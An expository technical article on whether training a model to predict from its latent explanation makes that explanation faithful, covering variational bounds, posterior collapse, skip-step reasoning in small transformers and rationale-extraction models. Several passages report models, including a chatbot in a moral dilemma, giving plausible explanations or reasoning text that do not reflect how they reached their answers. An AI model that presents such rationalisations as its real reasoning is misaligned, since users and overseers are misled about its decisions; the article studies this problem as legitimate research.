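# Training a model to rely on its latent explanation, and whether that makes the explanation faithful

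## What it means for a prediction to rest on an explanation

Some machine-learning models return an explanation along with each prediction. A fact-checking system may output "refuted" with two sentences about the evidence, and a language model may write out several lines of arithmetic before it gives a sum. Users want the explanation to describe how the model reached its output. Researchers have tried to ensure this by designing the model or its training objective so that the prediction has to depend on the explanation. They hope this prevents the model from producing explanations that merely justify a prediction after the fact.

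*Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduces the subject with a restaurant review: "The only thing more wonderful than the food is the service." In the paper's example, an annotator could justify the label by writing, "Positive, because the word 'wonderful' occurs within three words before the term food." The review is the input, x, the label "positive" is the prediction, y, and the sentence that justifies the label is the explanation, e. The generator is the part of the model that produces e, and the predictor is the part that produces y. These may be separate networks, or a single network that writes e and then y. The explanation could also be the highlighted word "wonderful", or a short list of concept values such as "food: good, service: good". In language models it is often a chain of thought,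 the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones in the training data. For a classifier, the usual loss is −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the correct label y for input x. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one. Computing it requires correct labels, which datasets generally include, but explanations are scarcer. Zhou and colleagues had 2,830 labelled restaurant reviews for training, and human explanations for 75 of them. For the rest, the explanation e is a latent variable, meaning it is part of the model but missing from the data. The model has to infer it, and what it infers depends on the training objective.

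### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in the opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that earlier work often conflated, though each can occur without the other. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the output.

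*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of an explanation that was plausible but not faithful. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which four men would die if a vehicle went straight on and four women would die if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men. The principle is reasonable, but it does not explain both answers, since the numbers were still equal. Such cases were a minority. Across 18 models, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five of the models that read them to predict wrongly what the explained model would do on a similar input. Overall, the explanations improved the readers' predictions, closing between 11 and 37 percent of the gap between their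 accuracy without explanations and perfect accuracy.

An explanation can also be faithful without being persuasive. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) describes a text classifier from earlier work that distinguished documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, largely by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". An explanation that listed those words would be faithful, but it would persuade nobody that a document was about atheism.

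Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility and cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring forecasts of the model's behaviour instead of opinions of the explanation's prose. The stakes are highest when an explanation is plausible but unfaithful and nobody notices. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a predicted risk of reoffending, takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning, and acts on it. They also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so some inputs will always reveal what it leaves out. It is therefore sensible to require that an explanation be faithful enough for a given use.

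### Where the explanation enters the computation

Whether e can be faithful depends in part on where it sits relative to y. A factorisation, which writes the joint probability of e and y as a product of successive steps, makes the order explicit. The explanation can come after the prediction:

p(y|x) p(e|x,y)

A classifier reads the review and outputs "positive", and a generator then writes a sentence, called a post-hoc explanation, from the review and that label. The explanation played no part in producing y, so it misleads whenever the generator has learned what people write about positive reviews rather than what the classifier responds to. If the classifier had learned that short reviews in the training set tend to be favourable, the generator would still write the same sentence about "wonderful". Jacovi and Goldberg use a generator of this kind, trained on human explanations, as an example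 of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness.

An explanation produced after the prediction can still carry a modest guarantee. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) proposes a model that predicts a label from the full text, selects a highlight, and then verifies that the predictor reaches the same label from the highlighted words alone. If it does, the highlight is real evidence for the decision, though not its cause, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim otherwise.

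Alternatively, the explanation can be a side input:

p(e|x) p(y|x,e)

The generator writes e from the review, and the predictor reads both the review and e. Ordinary chain of thought has this form, since a language model has access to both the question and its own reasoning when it writes its answer. The risk is a bypass, in which x influences y without going through e. The predictor may take the label straight from the review without using e, and the factorisation is the same whether or not it does.

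*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the dependence of a model's answer on its reasoning text can vary. The experiments kept the question fixed and replaced the reasoning text with random reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 99.8 to 99.4 percent on addition, but from 81.6 to 4.0 percent on multiplication. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell from 99.6 to 27.8 percent on addition when its written steps were randomised, but stayed at 99.4 percent when only the longer "thinking" before those steps was randomised. The paper distinguishes several causal patterns. In a causal chain, x determines e and e determines y. In a common-cause pattern, x produces both, and e merely accompanies the answer. In a full connection, y depends on both x and e. By the paper's tests, GPT-4 showed a common-cause pattern on addition and a causal chain on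 multiplication, so the pattern can change with the task even for a single model. A drop in accuracy proves that the answer responds to the text, but not that the original text described how the answer came about.

Finally, the explanation can be the only route from input to prediction:

p(e|x) p(y|e)

The predictor receives only e, not the review. If e is the highlighted word "wonderful", no other word can have influenced the predictor, so researchers have often called such models faithful by design. Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on social attribution, show how a reader can still be misled. They invent a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" correlates strongly with negative reviews in the training data, and that the generator has learned to highlight the sort of words that human annotators highlight. It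 may then highlight "disappointed" only because "Iran" has already moved it towards the negative label. The predictor receives "disappointed" and outputs "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" flips the label. The predictor did rely on "disappointed", but a reader who takes that word as the reason for the label is mistaken.

The restaurant example has a similar weakness. The annotator's sentence begins with the word "Positive", so a predictor that received only this sentence could read that word and ignore the part about "wonderful" and "food".

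The literature does not use separate names for these arrangements consistently. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a review of interpretability in language processing, reserves "explain-then-predict" for models that predict from the explanation alone. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses the same term but writes the predictor as p(y|x,e), so it receives the input as well as the explanation. Readers can tell the arrangements apart by checking which variables appear to the right of the bar, since those are what the predictor conditions on.

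### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

We need a few measures from information theory to say more exactly what it means for y to rest on e. The entropy of y, H(y), is the average number of bits needed to encode it. It is one bit if "positive" and "negative" are equally likely, and zero if the label is certain. H(y|e) is the average entropy of y that remains once e is known. Mutual information, I(e;y) = H(y) − H(y|e), is the amount by which knowing e reduces the entropy of y on average. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) describes it as roughly the number of random bits that two variables share. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

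Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

The divergence of p from q is zero when the two agree, and it grows as p puts more probability on outcomes that are unlikely under q. It is not a true distance, since swapping p and q can change the result. If a predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 when it has the review and the explanation, but 0.5 when it has only the explanation, the divergence of the first distribution from the second is about 0.53 bits. Averaging this quantity over inputs and explanations gives the conditional mutual information, I(x;y|e), an identity that *Simulating Noisy Channel Interaction* (2014) lists among its standard facts. It also equals H(y|e) − H(y|x,e), which is how much x reduces uncertainty about y once e is known.

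*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses these measures to define three properties of a chain of thought, then turns those properties into metrics and training methods. The same definitions work for any e.

An explanation e is sufficient if H(y|e) is low, meaning that e leaves little uncertainty about the label y. Human explanations often come close to determining the label. Camburu and colleagues collected explanations for the task of labeling whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither, and a classifier that read only the explanation recovered the annotators' label 96.83 percent of the time. But their paper also includes an example of an insufficient explanation. "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why it contradicts "There is no person in the park", so someone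 who has only the explanation cannot tell which label it belongs to.

An explanation e is complete if the conditional mutual information I(x;y|e) is near zero, meaning that the input x provides almost no information about the prediction y beyond what e already provides. Completeness holds by construction when the predictor sees only e. If the predictor also sees x, a value above zero indicates that some information from x reaches the prediction without passing through e.

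An explanation is necessary if intervening on e changes y. Unlike the other two properties, which concern how x, e and y vary together, necessity can't be established from any number of transcripts. Establishing it requires altering e and observing what happens to y.

Small changes to the restaurant review example show that an explanation can have some of these properties without others. Suppose a classifier labels the review, and a generator then writes "Positive, because the food is wonderful". The explanation e is sufficient because anyone who reads it knows the label, and it is complete because x adds nothing more. But e is not necessary, because replacing it with a line of poetry would not change the label.

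Now suppose the predictor sees only e, and the generator writes "The review compares two things" for every review. If the predictor then outputs "positive" half the time, H(y|e) is one bit, so e is not sufficient. But e is complete, because x can affect the prediction only through e. It is also necessary if a different sentence, such as "The reviewer loved the food", would have made "positive" nearly certain.

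An explanation can be necessary without being sufficient or complete. Suppose "positive" means that the reviewer praised both the food and the service. The explanation e covers only the food, so the predictor takes the food from e and the service from x. If half of all reviews praise the food and half, independently, praise the service, then bad food in e determines the label, while good food leaves one bit of uncertainty. H(y|e) is therefore half a bit on average. The review would remove that uncertainty, so I(x;y|e) is also half a bit, and e is neither sufficient nor complete. It is still necessary in the running example, because changing "the food is good" to "the food is bad" in the explanation changes the label from positive to negative.

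No explanation can be perfectly sufficient yet incomplete, so that combination is missing from these cases. The information the input adds to the explanation, I(x;y|e), equals H(y|e) − H(y|x,e). Because entropy is never negative, this cannot exceed H(y|e), which is zero when the explanation fully determines the prediction. Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, which is too strong if all the quantities describe the same model. In practice, they estimate sufficiency with a separate reference model that takes the explanation as input. The bound need not hold for that estimate, because the reference model may assign high probability to an answer that the original model did not give.

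Jia and colleagues hold that a faithful chain of thought needs all three properties, but having all three may not be enough. In the invented film review, the highlighted word "disappointed" can determine the label, no other word reaches the predictor, and a different highlight could change the output, yet the decisive word was "Iran". For any training objective of this kind, we still need to establish which of the three properties a loss can produce and whether having all three makes an explanation faithful.

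## Why likelihood alone does not make a model use its explanation

When explanations are missing from the data, an obvious objective is to make the correct label probable and let training find whatever explanations help. The probability of the label is then an average over every explanation the generator might write:

p(y|x) = Σₑ p(e|x) p(y|x,e)

Zhou and colleagues started from this objective when they trained their review classifier. The explanation appears only inside the objective's sum, so a model scores well whenever the average is high, even if every explanation leads to the same prediction. In the reviews published by the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, one reviewer of their paper argued at length that the resulting sentences do not explain the model's decisions.

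### A lower bound on the likelihood

The sum runs over every possible sentence, which makes it impossible to compute. Variational inference replaces it with a quantity that is computable and never larger. The method introduces a second distribution over explanations, q(e|x,y), which has access to the correct label as well as the review. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the sum unchanged but turns it into an average over explanations drawn from q:

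log p(y|x) = log Σₑ q(e|x,y) · [p(e|x) p(y|x,e) / q(e|x,y)]

Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Writing E_q for the average over explanations drawn from q, this gives

log p(y|x) ≥ E_q[log p(y|x,e)] − D(q(e|x,y)‖p(e|x))

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. Its first term is high when explanations drawn from q lead the predictor to the correct label. The second term penalizes the KL divergence between q's distribution over explanations, which is conditioned on the label, and the generator's, which is conditioned only on the review.

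How far the bound falls short of the likelihood matters later. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, give the difference as another KL divergence. In the present notation it is

log p(y|x) − bound = D(q(e|x,y)‖p(e|x,y))

Here p(e|x,y) = p(e|x) p(y|x,e) / p(y|x) is the true posterior, the distribution over explanations that Bayes' rule gives once the label is known. The bound equals the likelihood only if q equals this posterior.

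Zhou and colleagues raise the bound with expectation–maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between two updates. The E-step holds the predictor fixed and trains the generator to match the true posterior over explanations. At this stage, the generator receives both the review and its label. An explanation has a high posterior probability if it is likely given the review alone and the predictor gives the correct label a high probability when it receives that explanation. Where a human explanation exists, the generator also trains on it.

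The M-step holds the generator fixed and trains the predictor to output y. According to the derivation, the predictor should take x and an explanation drawn from q as input. But q needs the label, which is unavailable at test time, and Zhou and colleagues found that explanations generated without a label were often irrelevant or misleading. Their predictor instead takes the review and ten explanations retrieved from similar examples, so it receives explanations of other sentences, whereas e in the bound is an explanation of x.

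Researchers now apply the same bound to language models that reason before they answer. In *RAVR* (2025), e is the reasoning text, q generates it given the reference answer, and the answer's likelihood is still conditioned on both the question and the reasoning. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) prompts q with a correct answer and an instruction to reverse-engineer the steps that lead to it, including correcting errors and reassessing earlier conclusions. The training text therefore describes finding an answer that the model already had. At test time, the model has no reference answer and reasons before it answers, which differs from how Zhou and colleagues use their explanations.

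### The explanation that the user sees

Given a new review, the system of Zhou and colleagues retrieves ten explanations, and the predictor outputs a label from the review and those ten. The generator then writes a new explanation from the review and the predicted label, and the system displays that one. The displayed explanation is therefore post-hoc, even though explanations were latent variables throughout training.

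The fourth reviewer of the paper by Zhou and colleagues had expected from the introduction that the predictor would factor through the explanation, so that x could influence y only through e. Any two inputs with the same explanation would then receive the same label, and a user who had seen one explained prediction could safely infer others. The actual system does not guarantee this, and the reviewer considered it no more explainable than a classifier with a separate explanation writer attached. The reviewer thought the useful part was retrieving explanations from nearby inputs, which gives the classifier a better learning signal.

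The reviewer tested the idea on the restaurant example, where the stated reason for "positive" is that "wonderful" occurs within three words before "food". Consider the review "if anything here is wonderful, its food sure isn't." The stated reason applies here too, so anyone who took it as a description of the model would expect "positive" again, but a good model would output "negative". Zhou and colleagues replied that their model could learn to explain such cases if the human explanations contained more complicated rules, such as ones mentioning "but" and "isn't". That would improve the explanation of the second review. After reading the reply, the reviewer pointed out that it would not fix the explanation of the first, which had already led the reader to predict the wrong output.

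The reviewer recommended either withdrawing the claims about interpretability or showing the latent explanations that the predictor had actually used. If those were worse, the reviewer would accept the conclusion that the model is worse at explaining its decisions than at producing pleasant rationalisations. Using the latent explanations would at least supply "some kind of loss that pushes the model in the right direction". The reviewer added that even this would carry no guarantee as long as the predictor sees x, and would have preferred a predictor that did not see it. The reviewer did not recommend rejecting the paper, because they thought most work on explanation generation had the same fault.

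Zhou and colleagues' Broader Impact statement concedes that the generator's explanations are "not necessarily informative about how the model makes its predictions", since the model is free to produce whatever seems to go with its label. They call this a common drawback of explanation generators and argue that their framework partially mitigates it, because the classifier receives generated explanations through retrieval during training. Retrieval does give the generator's output some general influence on the classifier, but it does not connect the explanation shown for a particular review to that review's label, and nothing in the objective penalises an explanation that misdescribes the decision.

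Zhou and colleagues randomly replaced 80 percent of the words in the retrieved explanations, which gives some evidence of how far the predictor relies on them. They measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on restaurant and laptop reviews. The baseline is BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on the same labels without explanations.

| Explanations available to the predictor | Restaurant F1 | Laptop F1 |
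|---|---|---|
| None (BERT alone) | 75.4 | 72.4 |
| 80% of words randomised | 73.2 | 70.9 |
| Equal mix of original and randomised | 76.9 | 74.0 |
| Original (full method) | 77.8 | 75.2 |

Randomising the words lowered the score by 4.6 points on restaurants and 4.3 on laptops, so the predictor had not learned to ignore the explanations altogether. But these drops overstate how much the explanations contribute. The model does worse with randomised text than BERT does with no explanations at all, so the random words themselves cause part of the drop. Intact explanations improve on BERT alone by 2.4 points on restaurants and 2.8 on laptops, so most of the correct labels evidently come from the review.

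A larger limitation is that the experiment altered the retrieved explanations but not the displayed one, which cannot affect the label. Human ratings do not make up for this because they measure plausibility. Five graduate students rated the displayed explanations an average of 4.20 out of 5 for correctness and 3.51 for consistency with the prediction, both higher than for the other generators compared.

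The method did well at learning from few labels. When Zhou and colleagues hid most of the labels, it reached an F1 of 59.5 on restaurant reviews, compared with 47.2 for self-training, a standard technique in which a classifier labels extra examples for itself. Explanations can evidently help a classifier learn even if a user can't tell from them why it made a given decision.

### Two models with the same likelihood

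Displaying the latent explanation, as the reviewer proposed, would not establish whether training makes the predictor depend on it. A small example shows that the likelihood can be the same whether or not the predictor uses the explanation.

Take a review whose correct label is "positive", and let the generator choose between two sentences, one praising the food and one complaining about it. In one model, the predictor ignores the sentence and gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 either way. The average over sentences is of course also 0.9. In a rival model, the predictor follows the sentence exactly, with "positive" certain after praise and "negative" certain after a complaint, and the generator writes praise 90 percent of the time. The probability of the correct label is

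0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Both models score log₂ 0.9, or about −0.15 bits, even though the explanation determines the label in one and has no effect in the other.

The same tie arises for any model that uses e. We can replace its predictor with one that ignores the explanation and outputs the average Σₑ p(e|x) p(y|x,e), computed from x. The new model has the same likelihood on every input. This is possible because the generator's only input is x, so its explanation cannot contain information about the label that x lacks.

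The argument does require a predictor that can compute the average directly. That is a safe assumption for sentiment in a short review, but it may not hold for a long calculation. When it doesn't, a model that writes out intermediate results and uses them can achieve a higher likelihood than one that does not. GPT-4's multiplication looks like an example, since its accuracy collapsed when Fu and colleagues substituted random reasoning. So likelihood can favour reliance on e, but only where computing the average directly is too hard for the predictor.

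Variational training maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood. Although the two models have the same likelihood, the bound favors the one that ignores the sentence. In that model, knowing the label doesn't help predict which sentence the generator wrote, so the true posterior is p(e|x). If q copies the generator, the bound is exact and the score remains −0.15 bits.

For the model that follows the sentence, a "positive" label means that the generator must have written praise, so the bound is exact only if q puts all its probability on praise. If q puts any probability on the complaint, the bound falls to minus infinity, because q sometimes proposes the complaint and the predictor then gives the correct label zero probability.

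The penalty is still large when the predictor is less rigid. Let it give a probability of 0.99, instead of 1, to whichever label the sentence supports. The generator must then write praise about 90.8 percent of the time to keep the likelihood at 0.9, and the true posterior probability of praise is about 99.9 percent. Suppose that q has learned to give praise 95 percent. The divergence of q from the true posterior is

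0.95 log₂(0.95/0.999) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.001) ≈ 0.21 bits

This lowers the bound from −0.15 to about −0.36, the score of a model that ignores the explanation and gives the correct label a probability of only 0.78. A five-percent error in q therefore makes a model that follows its explanation score much worse than an equally accurate model that ignores it. Improving q shrinks the penalty, but even a perfect q only makes the two models score the same.

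### Posterior collapse

Researchers have studied this failure for years in variational autoencoders, which train on the same kind of bound. These models encode an input, such as a sentence or an image, as a latent code, and a decoder reconstructs the input from the code. Kim and colleagues report that when the decoder for text is a recurrent network that also sees the preceding words, it often learns to predict each word from those words. The code then becomes irrelevant and q drifts to the prior, the distribution of codes before the model has seen any data, which is called posterior collapse.

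Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argued that in most practical cases the code would go unused even with perfect optimisation. Many researchers had blamed the optimisation, because the code is uninformative early in training and the model can avoid the KL penalty by not using it. But using the code also worsens the training objective whenever q differs from the true posterior, and in practice it always differs a little. A decoder powerful enough to do without the code avoids this loss, because the true posterior is then the prior, which q can match easily. This difference breaks the tie in the restaurant example. Chen and colleagues concluded that a decoder will model everything it can without the code, and that only the remainder goes into the code.

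Better inference does not solve the problem either. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that the true posterior equals the prior if and only if the likelihood of the data does not vary with the latent variable. They illustrate this with 5,000 data points from two well-separated clusters and a model whose latent variable is cluster membership. One setting of the parameters recovers the two clusters. Another gives both clusters the distribution of the whole dataset and uses a flexible decoder to produce the two groups. Both settings achieve the maximum likelihood, but in the second, cluster membership carries no information about the data. Bayes' rule gives the same result for explanations. For a given x and y, the posterior p(e|x,y) equals p(e|x) exactly when the label is equally probable after every explanation that the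 generator might write.

A predictor that sees both x and e most closely resembles a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder produces y from an input x and a latent code. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) derives the optimal solutions of a linear version. The more strongly x and y are correlated, the more dimensions of the code collapse, and if y is identical to x, they all do. Experiments with non-linear networks showed the same pattern. Each model was trained on a single handwritten digit (1, 9 or 7) and had to produce the rest of the image from its bottom-left quarter. Collapse was worst for 1, where a linear rule leaves the least of the image unexplained, and mildest for 7, where it leaves the most.

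If this carries over to explanations, the predictor will use the explanation less when the label is easier to predict from the input. A classifier could then rely least on its explanations where it is most accurate. It is uncertain whether the result does carry over, because Dang and colleagues analysed numerical codes whose prior does not depend on x. Collapse is also harder to notice in text. A collapsed numerical code is recognisable as random noise, but a collapsed explanation still comes from p(e|x), and a generator that starts from a pretrained language model can write a fluent and relevant sentence about the review whether or not the predictor uses it.

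The usual remedies either change how training proceeds or weaken the decoder. One remedy that Kim and colleagues list is to multiply the KL penalty by a weight that rises from zero to one during training. This helps the model start using the code, but once the weight reaches one, the objective and its optimum are the same as in the original. Another is to delete words at random from the decoder's context. Chen and colleagues restrict the decoder further, letting their image decoder see only a small window of neighbouring pixels. The window is enough to model texture but not overall shape, so information about shape has to pass through the code. When the code is an explanation, the corresponding step is to withhold x from the predictor.

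Kim and colleagues also advise reporting the two terms of the bound separately, since models with the same total can divide it differently. A KL term near zero is a useful warning that the predictor may ignore e, but it is not proof. If a generator always writes the correct explanation, the label adds nothing to what x already determined, and q can equal p(e|x) without any loss. The bound is then perfect whether the predictor follows the explanation or computes the label from x.

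### When ordinary training skips the written step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied which of these solutions training finds when the objective scores them equally. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on next-token prediction, in which a model maximises the probability of each symbol given the symbols before it. Here e is part of the training data, so there is no sum over explanations and no q, but the predictor still sees x and e together.

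Each of the two million training examples is a short calculation modulo 97, so results wrap around after 96. The input x has the form a × b − c or a × b + c, the written step e replaces the product with its value d, and y is the result. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, which gives 96. The researchers then corrupted some of the examples. They replaced a or b in the input with a random number, with a probability called the prompt noise, and replaced d in the written step, with a probability called the reasoning noise. The final answer was always correct for the original calculation.

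The researchers distinguish two ways of producing the answer. In stepwise reasoning, the model computes y from e without using x, while in skip-step reasoning it computes y from x without using e. Both give the same answer on uncorrupted examples, so to tell them apart, the researchers replaced d in the model's own written step with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

With no noise, either rule, or any mixture of the two, achieves zero loss on the answer. The trained model still reasoned step by step, and its answer changed when the written step did. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simpler rules before more complex ones. Computing y from e takes one operation, compared with two from x.

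The researchers tested this explanation in two ways. First, they used longer inputs with three operations, such as (a + b) × c − d, which widen the gap in difficulty. Models trained on these inputs tolerated more reasoning noise before they began to skip the intermediate step, although the comparison is not entirely clean because the modulus also changed from 97 to 29. Second, they swapped the order, putting the simple expression first and the complicated one in the place of the reasoning. The model still computed its answer from the simple expression, which now meant ignoring the intermediate step. It had evidently not learned to rely in general on whatever comes just before the answer.

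Noise makes the likelihood higher under one rule than another. For each level of prompt noise, the researchers found a threshold of reasoning noise below which the models remained almost entirely stepwise, even where skipping the step would have given a slightly lower loss. Once reasoning noise exceeded that threshold, changes to the written step quickly stopped affecting the answers.

In one training run with prompt noise of 1 percent and reasoning noise of 10 percent, the model first learned to compute y from the written step e. This limited its accuracy to about 90 percent, because one written step in ten was wrong. It later switched to computing y from x and reached about 99 percent. When x and e imply different answers, the odds are about 11 to 1 that the error is in e (0.10 × 0.99 against 0.01 × 0.90). A model that kept following e in those cases would usually be wrong, so maximising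 likelihood trains it to follow x instead. With the noise levels reversed, the model settled on stepwise reasoning.

Between the two phases, the model used both expressions. If they agreed, it gave the answer they implied, and if they disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all the numbers. Its average uncertainty rose during this period while its loss continued to fall. Wang, Alazali and Zhong interpret this behavior as an early form of self-verification. The behavior is also an intermediate case for faithfulness, because the written step affects the answer but x also affects it by a separate route.

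Another experiment looked for shortcuts, but its results cannot distinguish the use of a shortcut from correct arithmetic. The inputs had the form (a − b) × c modulo 38, with a written step d × c, and Wang, Alazali and Zhong singled out inputs where c was 0, 2 or 19, values that they treat as clues to the answer. On these inputs the answers responded less to changes in d, which they take as a sign that the model was bypassing the step. But if c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, and if c is 19, only whether d is odd or even matters. A model that computed its answer entirely from the written step would therefore also respond less to changes in d on these inputs.

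The main pattern held under several variations, including other moduli and a deeper network. With five layers instead of three, the model switched to skipping the step much sooner, as expected if greater capacity makes the bypass easier to learn. Whether large language models behave the same way is unknown. Their written steps often save far more work than a single multiplication, which should favour using the steps, and many of these models also undergo reinforcement learning, which the study did not include. Even in this simple setting, the noise levels did not fully determine the outcome. When the researchers drew three training sets from the same distribution with different random seeds, both the timing of the phases and the model's final phase varied.

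## Predicting from the explanation alone

The reviewer who criticised Zhou and colleagues would have preferred a predictor that could not see the review at all. A bottleneck objective trains that kind of predictor, which receives e and nothing else, so the probability of the label becomes

p(y|x) = Σₑ p(e|x) p(y|e)

This sum is as hard to compute as the earlier one, so researchers usually minimise the average loss over explanations that the generator samples:

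loss = E[−log p(y|e)], with e drawn from p(e|x)

This loss is the negative evidence lower bound with the generator as q, so the KL term is zero. It is stricter than the likelihood. If one explanation in ten leads the predictor to the wrong label, the large loss on that explanation raises the average, even when the other nine lead it to the right one.

### What the bottleneck guarantees

Inputs with the same explanation always receive the same distribution over labels. Suppose the generator produces the same e for two reviews, x₁ and x₂. The predictor's output depends only on e and on its own fixed parameters, so

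p(y|x₁,e) = p(y|e) = p(y|x₂,e)

When a model predicts from the explanation alone, users benefit only if they see everything the predictor receives. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, blank out the unselected parts of an input and then add position information, so their predictor knows where each selected word stood. Two reviews with the same highlighted words in different places therefore give the predictor different explanations, although a list of the words would look the same to a user.

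The bottleneck also makes every explanation complete. The distribution over y is the same with x as without it, so every ratio in the KL divergence is one:

D(p(y|x,e)‖p(y|e)) = Σ p(y|e) log₂ [p(y|e)/p(y|e)] = 0

Averaging over inputs and explanations gives I(x;y|e) = 0. This holds for any parameters, trained or untrained.

Training adds something that the likelihood could not provide while x was visible. Earlier, we could replace any predictor that used e with one that computed the same average from x. That replacement is no longer available, because a predictor that ignores e must now give every input the same answer. Write y* for the correct label, to distinguish it from the model's prediction y. The average loss in bits can't fall below H(y*|e), which equals H(y*) − I(e;y*), and therefore

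I(e;y*) ≥ H(y*) − loss

If "positive" and "negative" are equally common, H(y*) is one bit, so a loss of 0.2 bits on new reviews proves that the explanations carry at least 0.8 bits about the label. The explanations are also necessary to a degree, because if the model's outputs differ between two reviews, the explanations must differ, and swapping the explanations would swap the outputs.

These statements can all be true without e being informative to a reader. For example, they would all hold for a generator that copied the whole review into e. Bottleneck objectives therefore also need a way to keep e short or readable.

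### Selecting words from the input

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design that most later work on extracted explanations builds on. It used reviews from BeerAdvocate, where users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. Given a review with five stars for appearance, a generator should select a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and a predictor should recover the rating from that phrase. The training data contain ratings but no highlighted phrases.

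For each word t, the generator sets mₜ to 1 if it selects the word and to 0 otherwise. The selected words form e, and f(e) is the rating that the predictor computes from them. Each selection has a cost:

cost = (f(e) − y*)² + λ₁ Σ mₜ + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

The squared error is small when the selected words are enough to recover the rating. The λ₁ term penalizes each selected word, and the λ₂ term penalizes each start or stop of a selection, which favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ in their tests of the selected phrases. With this setting, the penalty for three adjacent words in the middle of a review is 3λ₁ + 2 × 2λ₁ = 7λ₁, while the penalty for three isolated words is 3λ₁ + 6 × 2λ₁ = 15λ₁.

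The average review has 145 words and so 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, far too many to sum over. Training samples a few selections instead. Because ∇p(e|x) = p(e|x) ∇log p(e|x), the gradient of the expected cost for the generator's parameters is itself an average over samples:

∇E[cost] = E[cost · ∇log p(e|x)]

REINFORCE trains the generator by shifting probability from selections with high loss towards those with low loss at each update. The predictor learns from the same samples by ordinary gradient descent. The generator's training signal is noisy because the loss rates each selection as a whole and does not show which words helped.

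Lei and colleagues tested the selections on about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked what each sentence was about. Of the words selected for appearance, 96.3 percent came from sentences about appearance. The figures for smell and palate were 95.1 and 80.2 percent. A model that weights words by attention reached 80.6 percent for appearance, 88.4 for smell and 65.3 for palate. These percentages measure agreement with people, so they bear on plausibility. They also depended on the choice of training data. Ratings of different aspects correlate strongly, so Lei and colleagues trained on subsets where the correlation was weaker, because the model might otherwise confuse one aspect with another.

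Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found joint training unreliable. When they rebuilt the model of Lei and colleagues with BERT and trained it to classify single sentences from film reviews, its F1 score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across five random seeds. Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts separately. A support model first learns to classify the full text. An extractor then keeps the words with the highest importance scores, which are based on the support model's attention weights or gradients. Finally, a new classifier learns from the extracted snippets alone. The importance scores need not faithfully explain the support model, because only the new classifier makes the final predictions.

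On the same sentences, the best version of FRESH scored 0.81, and its scores varied by only 0.02 between seeds. It did better than joint training on four of five datasets and about equally well on the other. Jain and colleagues also asked people to label texts from the snippets alone. For film reviews, people were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent when they read random passages of the same length. For reading-comprehension questions, they were right 69 percent of the time with the snippets, 65 percent with random passages, and 87 percent with passages that other people had chosen. The snippets therefore vary in how useful they are to a reader, even though the classifier is guaranteed to rely on them in both tasks.

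### What happens to the unselected text

Both designs guarantee that text the generator leaves out contributes nothing to the prediction, a property that *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls "certification of exclusion". Attention weights do not provide this guarantee, since a word with a small weight can still affect the output. The guarantee depends on removing the excluded words before the predictor processes the text. In a transformer, the internal vector for "wonderful" can contain information from every other word in the review, so a system that selected among those vectors could still use information from excluded words.

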